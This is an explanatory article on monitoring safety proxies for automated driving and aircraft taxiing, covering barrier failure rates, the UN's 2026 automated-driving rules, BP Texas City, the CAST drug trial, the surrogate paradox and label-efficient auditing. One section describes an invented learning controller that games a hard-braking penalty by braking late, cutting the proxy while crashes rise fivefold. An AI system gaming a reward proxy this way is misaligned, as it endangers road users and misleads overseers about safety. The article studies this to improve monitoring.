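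If the counts are accurate, barrier failures can reveal a change far sooner than excursions. If the failover's failure rate rose from 25% to 40%, the evidence rule used earlier would require about 85 demands. With markings hidden in 5% of operations, collecting them would take 1,700 operations in these conditions, or 17 days at 100 a day. The same increase would raise the excursion risk from 1.6 to about 2.5 in 100,000, which would take about 58 years to detect from excursions.

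### Following the risk ratio over time

Denney and Pai suggest fitting a straight line to successive risk ratios. An upward slope would indicate practical drift, and a steeper slope would mean the risk was growing faster. An absolute risk of one in a million is hard to verify, but a ratio is less affected by some estimation errors. If engineers have misjudged an unchanged barrier by the same factor in both estimates, the error cancels out, at least along a single path through the diagram.

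The beta update responds slowly to change, however, because it treats the barrier's integrity as fixed and gives old tests the same weight as new results. Suppose the failover suddenly starts to work only half the time. After 32 more demands, the estimate would be about 0.625, halfway from 0.75 to the true value of 0.5. A longer test record before deployment would slow the update further. The running-risk test has the same weakness.

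Successive estimates also share most of their data, so one unlucky week raises all the ratios that follow. A standard trend test assumes independent points, so it would overstate the certainty of the slope. An operator could instead compare each month's results separately with the original tests, which would give noisier but more independent estimates.

The uncertainty in each estimate is also large. The updated integrity of 0.714 has a 95% range of roughly 0.57 to 0.84, which includes the original 0.75. Their prototype software uses only the averages to calculate risk, and they plan to include the uncertainties later.

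### The last barrier

Emergency braking accounts for most of the final increase in the example. An integrity of 0.96 means it fails in 4% of cases. Since this change multiplied the risk by about ten, the earlier failure rate must have been about 0.4%.

The example doesn't include the data behind the 0.96. If the airport had to learn that figure from real emergency stops, detecting the change would take about 80 stops under the evidence rule, and about three of those aircraft would leave the runway. Each failure of the last barrier is an accident, so counting those failures means counting accidents again.

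At 100 operations a day in these conditions, a risk of 2.4 in 10,000 means an excursion about every six weeks, so the period without accidents would not last long.

Test stops and measured stopping distances would again give earlier warning, and the airport could also record every stop that starts later than the safety case allows.

Earlier barriers can be hard to measure too. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, give the example of a self-driving car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing. The probability of missing one is a critical indicator, but the car can't measure it directly in service. They suggest proxies such as the perception model's estimated uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. Monitoring this barrier therefore has the same problems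 as estimating errors without labels, including failing to notice when a model is confidently wrong.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying failure rates makes the calculation powerful, but it can badly understate the risk if the failures have a common cause. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate the benefit of redundancy with a car that has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. It brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, so the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

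p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Supporting the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the assumption of independence replaces 99% of the test data.

A rare common cause could undo most of that gain. Suppose heavy spray blinds two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The chance of missing a pedestrian becomes about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate. The 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full framework includes a separate study of dependent performance.

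Barriers can also become more dependent on each other in service without affecting any single barrier's indicator. Suppose two barriers each fail on 10% of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of demands. If an update makes both rely on the same camera, they might start to fail on the same occasions, and the joint failure rate could reach 10%. The risk would be ten times as high, although each barrier would still fail on 10% of demands. To detect this, an operator would have to record whether the barriers failed together.

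Practical drift is a common cause, because the same pressure to handle more aircraft can weaken several barriers at once, even if they share no equipment. Testing emergency braking on a dry runway at noon would also reveal little about how it performs in the conditions that have already caused the failover to fail.

### Hazards missing from the diagram

A risk calculation includes only the hazards that someone has thought of. In the earlier example of a misleading temporary line, the markings are visible and the controller works as designed, so neither threat in the diagram has occurred. The aircraft can still steer towards the edge of the runway, but the calculated risk stays at its baseline as long as the listed threats and barriers behave normally.

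Werling and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have overlooked some hazardous scenarios, that real conditions may differ from the developers' assumptions, and that scenarios may become more or less common over time, possibly because of the automated cars.

Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators to find such gaps. Their "meta-indicators" flag a loss that occurred without warning from lower-level indicators, or a violated high-level claim with no violation below it. The first kind requires an accident, but the second can use less serious events. At the invented rate of 100 strays per million operations, an airport with 1,000 operations a day would have about three strays a month. If one occurred without any recorded threat or barrier failure, engineers would have reason to look for a path missing from the diagram.

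This check depends on an independent measurement of the aircraft's position, because a network misled by the temporary line would not register the stray.

### BMW's review of minimal-risk manoeuvres

BMW used some of these methods, in a framework described by Werling and colleagues, to support the approval of its Personal Pilot L3. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Before release, engineers estimate the frequency of each hazardous scenario, simulate how the car responds and add up the risk of injury. They also test which parts of the model affect the result most. In one illustrative case, the risk was about ten times the allowed level, and the car's own speed affected it most, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could travel than traffic in the next lane.

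After release, the company monitors the fleet for departures from expected behaviour. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safer state, such as a stop. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly on a stretch of road or in a region, preset criteria require an immediate shutdown of the system there.

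The manoeuvres are a useful leading indicator because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, and because people examine the cause of each one. Counts alone would be harder to interpret. If 1,000 road sections each averaged one manoeuvre a month, about four would have five or more in a typical month just by chance. Reviewing the individual events helps the team separate such coincidences from a fault.

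A search for local clusters could miss a software update that raised the rate of manoeuvres equally everywhere, so the company would also need to compare the whole fleet's rate with its earlier rate. An update that made the car worse at recognising danger might instead reduce the number of manoeuvres. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but they give no field rates, so readers can't check how well the monitoring detects drift.

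### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators are also making manufacturers monitor automated cars after approval. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving as both a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must maintain audited safety management systems, continuously monitor and report real-world performance, and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

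GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted on 24 June to establish the Global Technical Regulation, and three abstained. Each party must still decide how to bring it into national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that process. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. An official United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them do.

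Two commentaries on the draft describe the monitoring duties in more detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. This last duty could help to fill gaps in a bow-tie diagram. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists three kinds of report:

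- prompt notification of critical occurrences
- short-term reports on significant and critical events
- periodic reports on wider trends.

The periodic reports are the most relevant to gradual drift, but their value depends on what they contain. In its comments to the US regulator, Consumer Reports argues that evaluating a system from crash counts also requires the number of miles driven. It also wants reports to include whether the system failed, left its approved operating conditions, asked a person to intervene or started to bring the car to a minimal-risk condition. Barrier monitoring similarly requires the number of demands, or times the barrier was needed, because ten failures of a backup system could be reassuring after 10,000 demands and alarming after 20.

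The monitoring is important because the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But in April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment as conceptual and not yet operational, although BMW's monitoring suggests that some manufacturers are further ahead.

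According to GlobalAutoRegs, leading metrics are among the subjects left for a second phase of work, with draft proposals due by January 2029. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of possible indicators on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of human drivers, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing gives 0.5, and time to collision scored 0.832. Vehicles usually come close together before they collide, so it is unsurprising that these measures distinguish the two to some extent. The scores don't show whether a fleet whose following distances shrink will have more crashes, or how many more.

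The same working group is discussing what manufacturers should record and report after a car brings itself to a minimal-risk stop. The UK listed this among its open questions in September.

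## When does a proxy stop tracking safety?

A measure that predicts one kind of accident may not predict another. Even a good predictor can fail once people or learning controllers try to improve the score, or once a company changes what the measure counts.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) listed BP's way of measuring safety among the underlying causes.

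BP relied on the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. Most of these injuries come from simple accidents such as falls, and a leak that hurts nobody doesn't count. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior executive that the rate was the best ever. Yet losses of containment, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 60 between two such counts. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but the refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

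The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, at BP's five US refineries. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, senior managers considered intervening further at BP's Texas City refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

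The injury rate may well have measured everyday injuries accurately. But it failed the test that road-safety researchers apply to near-crashes, which is whether the proxy shares causes with the outcome it stands for. Gloves and handrails prevent everyday injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. Even a better indicator might not have been enough to prevent the explosion. Two months earlier, a consultants' survey had reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe among staff, and managers had accepted its findings.

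The CSB concluded that relying on such indicators was typical of the oil refining and chemical industries. EHS Today, a trade publication, quotes the board's chairman at the time as saying that several other investigations had found that companies focused on injury rates and overlooked process safety.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

A proxy can predict an outcome well even when changing the proxy doesn't improve the outcome. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether those drugs also prevent deaths.

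Researchers first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
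| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

The drugs did affect the proxy, since every patient in the comparison had already responded to one. They must have caused harm in some other way, which the researchers could not identify. The result is also limited to the heart conditions the trial studied, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to patients with other conditions.

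Comparing roads by their hard braking doesn't show what happens to safety when a software update makes a controller brake hard less often, just as comparing patients by their premature beats doesn't show what happens to their health when a drug suppresses those beats.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians use the word surrogate for a proxy that replaces the true outcome in a trial. Prentice's definition, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), is strict. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice the surrogate must be related to the outcome, and it must account for the treatment's whole effect:

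P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the true outcome. This condition failed in CAST. If it had held, and fewer premature beats still went with fewer deaths, the drugs would have saved lives by reducing premature beats.

If T is the software version and S is a near miss, the condition requires the conversion probability to be the same before and after an update. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify even in medicine, and that they match his definition only when the endpoints are binary. When accidents are rare, verifying the criteria would take as long as verifying the conversion probability.

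The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. For example, a hypothetical update to the taxiing controller damps the steering, so fewer operations are jerky, but the controller corrects sideways drift more slowly in every operation.

| Version | Jerky operations per million | Excursion risk if jerky | Excursion risk if smooth | Excursions per million |
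|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100,000 | 5 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 0.95 |
| New | 20,000 | 15 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 1.77 |

In both versions, a jerky operation is ten times as dangerous as a smooth one, so jerkiness still predicts danger well. But the update nearly doubles the excursions even though it removes 80% of the jerky operations.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule the paradox out. In terms of an update, they are:

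- better values of the proxy go with better outcomes
- the update moves the whole distribution of the proxy towards better values, or leaves it alone
- at each value of the proxy, outcomes are no worse after the update than before.

The steering update breaks the last condition, which concerns P(Y|X) with the proxy as X. An operator can't detect a change in P(Y|X) from unlabelled data, although they can check the condition on the proxy's distribution from the proxy alone.

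The condition on the distribution also requires more than a better average. Suppose each aircraft's closest distance to the runway's edge used to be 8 metres, where the risk of an excursion is 0.5 in a million. After an update, 90% stay 10 metres away, where the risk is 0.1 in a million, and 10% come within 2 metres, where it is 20 in a million. The average distance increases from 8 to 9.2 metres, but the overall risk rises from 0.5 to about 2.1 in a million. Prentice's equation still holds, because the risk at any given distance hasn't changed.

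*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the reversal can occur even when surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated. For instance, a safety score might equal the proxy under the old software and the proxy minus 3 under the new. If the update raises the proxy by 2, safety falls by 1. To exclude such reversals, the paper requires the surrogate's effect on the outcome to exceed a threshold, not merely to be positive. In this example, each point of the proxy would have to add more than 1.5 points of safety to outweigh the update's direct harm of 3 points.

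A treatment can also help patients on average while harming some of them. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse and a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse. Prentice's condition holds, and the treatment raises the average chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5% of people do worse with the treatment than they would have without it. An update could likewise reduce crashes overall while causing new ones at particular junctions, which is a reason to track proxies and incidents separately for each set of conditions.

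### When training aims at the proxy

The CAST drugs caused harm as a side effect. A learning controller can go wrong more directly if its training rewards it for improving the proxy, because training then favours any behaviour that does so, including behaviour that stops the proxy from tracking safety. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law.

In an invented example, a self-driving car meets 1,000 doubtful situations per million miles, such as a vehicle ahead that may or may not pull away. The car used to brake at once. From 15 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it stopped within 28 metres (v²/2a). Each stop counted as hard braking under the threshold of 3 metres per second squared used in the study of Californian and Virginian roads. Developers then add a penalty for hard stops to the training reward, and the controller learns to wait three quarters of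 a second before braking. In 800 of the situations, the other vehicle moves off and the car doesn't need to stop. In the other 200, the car has only 17 metres left and must brake at 6.7 metres per second squared. If one in 40 of these stops happens on a road too slippery for that, the car crashes five times per million miles.

| Per million miles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stops | 1,000 | 200 |
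| Typical deceleration in a hard stop (m/s²) | 4 | 6.7 |
| Conversion probability | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Crashes | 1 | 5 |

The proxy improves by 80% while crashes rise fivefold. A penalty for crashes in the reward might prevent this, but only if it is more than 200 times the penalty for a hard stop, because the change avoids 800 hard stops and adds four crashes. The crashes also have to appear in the training data. In 100,000 miles of training, the late-braking controller would have a 61% chance of no crash, in which case the data would show only the reduction in hard stops.

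The Texas City refinery provides a measured example involving people rather than a learning controller. In 2003, managers stopped counting on-time completion of process-safety tasks, such as fixes recommended after an incident, in the bonus formula. This left the injury rate as the only safety measure in the formula for 2003 and 2004. It counted for 10% of the bonus, while cost counted for 50%. On-time completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the bonus change.

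The completion rate may have fallen because staff did less of the work once it no longer paid, which would mean the incentive had improved safety. Or some of the tasks counted in the earlier 95% may never have been done, since the CSB found that employees at the refinery often ticked off safety tasks they had not completed. In that case, the incentive had raised the rate without improving safety. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but inspecting a few tasks marked complete could.

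### When the definition changes

A count can also change because someone has changed what it includes. Since 2018, Tesla has published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars driven without it. In January 2023 the company revised the past figures, saying they had included crashes with no airbag or other restraint deployment, counted some crashes more than once, and used faulty mileage records. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the revised Autopilot rates ranged from 10.8% lower to 12.7% higher than the originals, depending on the quarter.

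Corrections of this size can create or remove a trend, as two quarters a year apart show:

| Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles | Third quarter of 2019 | Third quarter of 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 23.0 | 21.8 | −5% |
| Revised figures | 26.0 | 19.6 | −25% |

Both sets of figures cover the same cars and crashes, so most of the improvement in the revised series comes from the change in counting. The revised figures may still be more accurate.

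Tesla also merged two categories of driving without Autopilot. In the first quarter of 2021, cars with other active safety features in use had 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles, and cars without them had 102.2. The merged rate is 101.6, which would mean the features were in use for only about 1% of those miles. That is hard to believe, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. Goodall considers several explanations, including missing crashes, and concludes that the discrepancy can't be resolved without more information from Tesla.

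The merger increased the apparent benefit of Autopilot. In the original figures for that quarter, cars with active safety features but without Autopilot crashed about twice as often per mile as cars using Autopilot. The only comparison left in the revised figures gives a ratio of 4.7. Neither ratio isolates Autopilot's effect, because drivers used it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

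Disengagement counts have a similar weakness. California publishes how many miles test cars drive between disengagements, when a person takes over the driving. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) calls the measure crude and notes that it includes disengagements unrelated to safety. Suppose a fleet reports 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, of which 20 prevented something dangerous. The next year, over the same distance, the company stops reporting routine disengagements and reports only the 40 that prevented something dangerous. The published distance between disengagements rises from 1,000 to 2,500 miles, although the number that prevented something dangerous has doubled.

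Even a stable definition can omit or underweight the most serious harms. The official US injury rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. Three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, the year managers reported their lowest injury rate ever.

An operator can guard against changes in a measure's definition by storing the raw events and calculating both the old and new versions for an overlapping period. Goodall could make his comparison because the Internet Archive had saved the original figures, which Tesla's website no longer showed.

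### Keeping signals out of training

Reserving some signals for monitoring can help protect against proxies that become targets. In the braking example, the controller trains on the number of hard stops. If engineers also record how hard each stop was and keep that measurement out of training, they will find that typical deceleration has risen from 4 to 6.7 metres per second squared.

Texas City again offers a rough real-world test. Bonuses there rewarded a lower injury rate but not fewer losses of containment. The injury rate improved while the number of losses of containment rose by half. This fits the idea that an unrewarded signal stays informative, but it's a single case, and the two measures covered different hazards. The signal also didn't help much, because BP tracked it without acting on it.

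A signal kept out of the reward can still stop tracking safety if engineers use it to choose which version to release. Suppose they train 20 equally safe versions and pick the one that scores best on a noisy reserved signal. On average, the winner will look nearly two standard deviations better than a typical version, purely by luck. Repeating this with every release turns the reserved signal into a target as well. Scores collected after release don't have this bias, because engineers didn't use them to choose the version.

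### Combining proxies and checking them against incidents

Using several proxies helps if a change that one fails to detect shows up in another. For example, late braking lowers the count of hard stops, but it also cuts the time to collision when the brakes engage from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. Neither measure would reveal brakes that fail only at full force, so the operator would add regular test stops. More proxies also mean more false alarms. Ten independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, would together raise about one every ten months.

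CAST is a warning against relying too heavily on monitoring several proxies. In the fuller results for encainide and flecainide, nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were as common with the drugs as with the placebo. A doctor who tracked these as well as premature beats would still have had no warning of the extra deaths.

That harm was visible only in outcomes, so operators also need to revalidate their proxies against whatever incidents occur. How quickly this detects a change depends on the size of the change. In the braking example, where the conversion probability rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, the evidence rule used earlier for excursions would trigger an alarm after about 80 hard stops and two crashes, or 400,000 miles. For the damped steering, where excursions rise from 0.95 to 1.77 per million operations, the alarm would take 16 million operations,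 or 45 years at 1,000 a day.

Large fleets could also copy CAST's design and give an update to a randomly chosen half of their cars. Both halves would drive in the same weather and, on average, on the same streets, which would remove most of the doubt about whether the update caused a difference between them. At Waymo's reported mileage and injury-crash rate, if an update doubled the rate, the updated half would typically have 54 injury crashes after 20 weeks and the other half 27.

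Statisticians have begun to estimate the risk of a reversal before the outcomes are known. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) uses an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome to assess a new one that measured only the surrogate. The method considers many possible relationships between the two that depart from the old one to a controlled degree, rather than assuming that the old one still holds. The share of them in which the treatment is harmful indicates how plausible the paradox is. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend the approach by using several completed studies to estimate how much the relationship tends to vary.

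In a simplified version of this calculation for software updates, suppose earlier updates typically changed the conversion probability by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. If a new update halves the number of near misses, the conversion probability would have to more than double for accidents to increase, and the chance of that is about 1%. If near misses fall by only 10%, the chance that accidents have increased is about 36%. Large improvements in a proxy are therefore more reliable evidence of improved safety than small ones, provided that the new update resembles the earlier ones. This condition fails if the new update was trained to reduce near misses and the earlier ones were not.

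So far, these methods have been tested only in medicine. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* reports results from simulations and two HIV trials, and Hsiao and Parast used simulations and schizophrenia trials. To use them, a manufacturer would need records of both proxies and accidents for many past versions, which is feasible for minor crashes but not for runway excursions.

### Severity as well as number

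A plain count of events ignores how severe each one was. Recording severity would expose both the late braking and the update that brought a tenth of aircraft within 2 metres of the runway's edge. It would not have helped in CAST, where the harm appeared only in deaths and cardiac arrests.

Warnings of this kind preceded the explosion at Texas City. In the five years before it, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not review the stored data. The CSB describes the events of the final startup as similar to the earlier ones but more serious.

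The gauge could not have measured that difference in degree, because it covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. A taxiing monitor would have the same defect if its camera could not detect the centreline when the aircraft was more than 5 metres away, because its data would omit the widest deviations.

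## What does a small number of labels buy?

If a camera loses the centreline when an aircraft strays more than 5 metres from it, the airport could still measure the aircraft's true position in some operations with a separate surveying instrument beside the runway. Each measurement is a label for the neural network's position estimate. How much a few hundred such labels reveal depends on how common the errors are and on which operations the airport measures.

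### Correcting many guesses

Let the loss be 1 if the network's position estimate is off by more than a metre, and 0 otherwise. A second model, here called the guesser, guesses this loss from the images alone, as the error estimators described earlier do. Guesses are cheap enough to average over thousands of operations, but the average will be wrong if the guesser overlooks more large errors than it invents. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average by measuring the guesser's own mistakes on a small labelled sample:

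estimated risk = average guessed loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases

Suppose the guesser flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled operations as having large errors. The airport measures another 200 operations, chosen at random. The guesser flags 10% of them, but 14% turn out to have large errors, so it underestimates the rate by 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. The labels alone would give 14%. The corrected figure is higher because, by chance, the guesser flagged a smaller share of the 200 measured operations than of the 10,000 unlabelled ones.

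This estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, however poor the guesses are. Let R be the true risk and G the guesser's average guess. The first term averages G and the second, the correction, averages R − G, so the sum averages R. For example, if the guesser reports a large error every time, G is 1 and the correction averages R − 1, so the sum still averages R.

The argument requires the labelled operations to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones, and the guesser must not have trained on the labelled ones. Its main advantage over estimates without labels is that it remains valid when P(Y|X) changes. If someone moves the camera's mounting, the new measurements show larger errors in the guesses, and the correction grows.

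Poor guesses do cost precision. The variance of the estimate is

variance of (true loss − guessed loss) / number of labels + variance of guessed loss / number of unlabelled cases

With thousands of unlabelled cases, the second part is tiny, but the first part is small only if the guesses are usually right. If the true rate is 16%, the guesser catches 60% of the large errors, and a fifth of its flags are false, the 95% range is about ±4.1 points, compared with ±5.1 for 200 labels alone. With the guesses, 200 labels give the same precision as about 300 labels without them.

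A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) multiplies every guess by a weight chosen from the data. With a weight of 0 the guesses have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, which makes the 200 labels worth about 340.

### One label and fifteen guesses at a time

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues added this correction to the running-risk test. They kept the alarm rule but replaced the plain averages of true losses with corrected estimates. Because these estimates are unbiased, the limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about the guesser. In most of the experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step, and was allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a stricter limit, an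 operator would have to wait longer for every alarm.

The first test used a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. A larger network supplied the guessed labels, and the experimenters gradually added noise to the photographs. The true risk crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same test with labels alone raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm during the experiment.

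In the second test, a small language model answered questions, and from step 200 the questions included ones it could not answer correctly. The risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with guesses and 530 without them.

The guesses cut the detection delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first test, and from 250 to 220 in the second. In the photograph test, that saved 40 labels but required more than 11,000 guesses. This is worthwhile if guesses take almost no resources to produce, but the operator still needs hundreds of labels.

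Better guessers helped more. Zhang and colleagues tried five language models as guessers, with a weight that the monitor adjusted as it ran, and the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest. With the weight fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with labels alone. In another experiment, an inaccurate guesser with a fixed weight could do worse than labels alone.

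A wider safety margin also offsets part of the gain. A plain loss lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate with a weight of 1 can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. The time-uniform bound has to allow for that wider range, so the alarm comes sooner only if the guesses reduce the variance substantially.

In these experiments, a label arrived at every step without delay. If labels come only at every tenth step, the method fills the gaps with a label-free bound, and its guarantee again depends on assumptions about how the guesses relate to the errors. Late labels also delay the corrections.

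### How much can guesses add?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit for yes-or-no losses. If ρ is the correlation between the guessed and true losses, then no unbiased method that uses random samples can multiply the value of the labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If a guesser's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true labels, adding them to 100 labels gives at most the precision of 133 labels alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 526. The predictions can at most double the effective number of labels when the guesser is no more accurate than the system it judges, and at most quadruple it when the guesser makes half as many mistakes as that system. In the published results reviewed, gains rarely exceed 50%.

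When failures are rare, a guesser that always reports "no failure" is nearly always right but adds no information, so high agreement doesn't guarantee any gain.

With few labels, even a well-chosen weight can make the estimate worse, because the same labels must also be used to judge how good the guesses are. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how much error is added by estimating the weight. For normally distributed data, the guesses help only if their correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102. The paper also finds that using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate can make the result look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting each step's weight from earlier steps only.

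When failures are rare, the guesses add almost no benefit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected automatic judge has its largest advantage over human labels when about half of the answers are right. If failures occur only once in 10,000 operations, even a guesser that catches all of them by flagging 1% of operations is wrong in 99 of every 100 flags. ρ² is then only about 0.01, so 1,000 labels combined with the guesses are worth about 1,010 labels without them. With the weight fixed at 1, the false flags would add so much noise that the airport would need about 98 times as many labels as it would without any guesses.

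### Auditing where failures are likely

The same flags are far more useful for deciding which operations to label. Suppose a failure is a position error of several metres, which the airport would discover only by measuring. If one operation in 10,000 fails, a thousand random audits would find 0.1 failures on average, and would find none about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, a thousand audits with no failures show only that the failure rate is below 30 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If all the failures are in the flagged 1% of operations, one flagged operation in 100 is a failure, and a thousand audits of flagged operations would find ten on average.

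Targeting saves labels, but it doesn't shorten the wait for failures to happen. Under the evidence rule used earlier for excursions, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 1,200 audits of flagged operations or about 120,000 random audits. But the airport needs 120,000 operations to collect 1,200 flagged ones, which takes four months at 1,000 a day. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives a similar warning about rare groups. If a group makes up 2% of a population, finding 500 members to label may require screening about 25,000 records.

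Audits are useful for finding hidden failures that can lead to a runway excursion, such as large position errors or a failover that starts late. They don't help detect excursions, because everyone notices when an aircraft leaves the runway.

Experiments with moderately rare errors confirm that targeting can save many labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests a method that divides the cases into groups, labels a fixed share of each group, and favours the cases within each group where the model seems likely to be wrong. On handwritten digits, where the model erred in about 1% of cases, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones.

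The gain was much smaller on other data. With 50 labels on breast-cancer records, favouring suspicious cases without grouping them first was slightly worse than random sampling, probably because the suspicion score didn't match the errors well. With grouping, the 50 labels were as useful as about 80 chosen at random. On another set of digits, grouping made targeting less efficient. An operator can't know in advance which of these results to expect, and none of the published comparisons involves errors as rare as one in 10,000.

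### Why some audits must stay random

Auditing only the flagged 1% of operations misses every failure outside that group. In the earlier example of a misleading temporary line, the images are sharp and the guesser flags none of them. If the line affects 5% of operations, auditing 200 operations at random would find about ten of these failures.

A few random audits of unflagged operations reveal only large changes in their failure rate. If a new fault causes five failures in 10,000 unflagged operations, it raises the total failure rate sixfold, but 200 random audits would find only 0.1 of those failures on average.

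Random audits also let the airport calculate an overall failure rate. A targeted sample contains too many failures, so each labelled case needs a weight:

weight = 1 / probability of choosing that case for an audit

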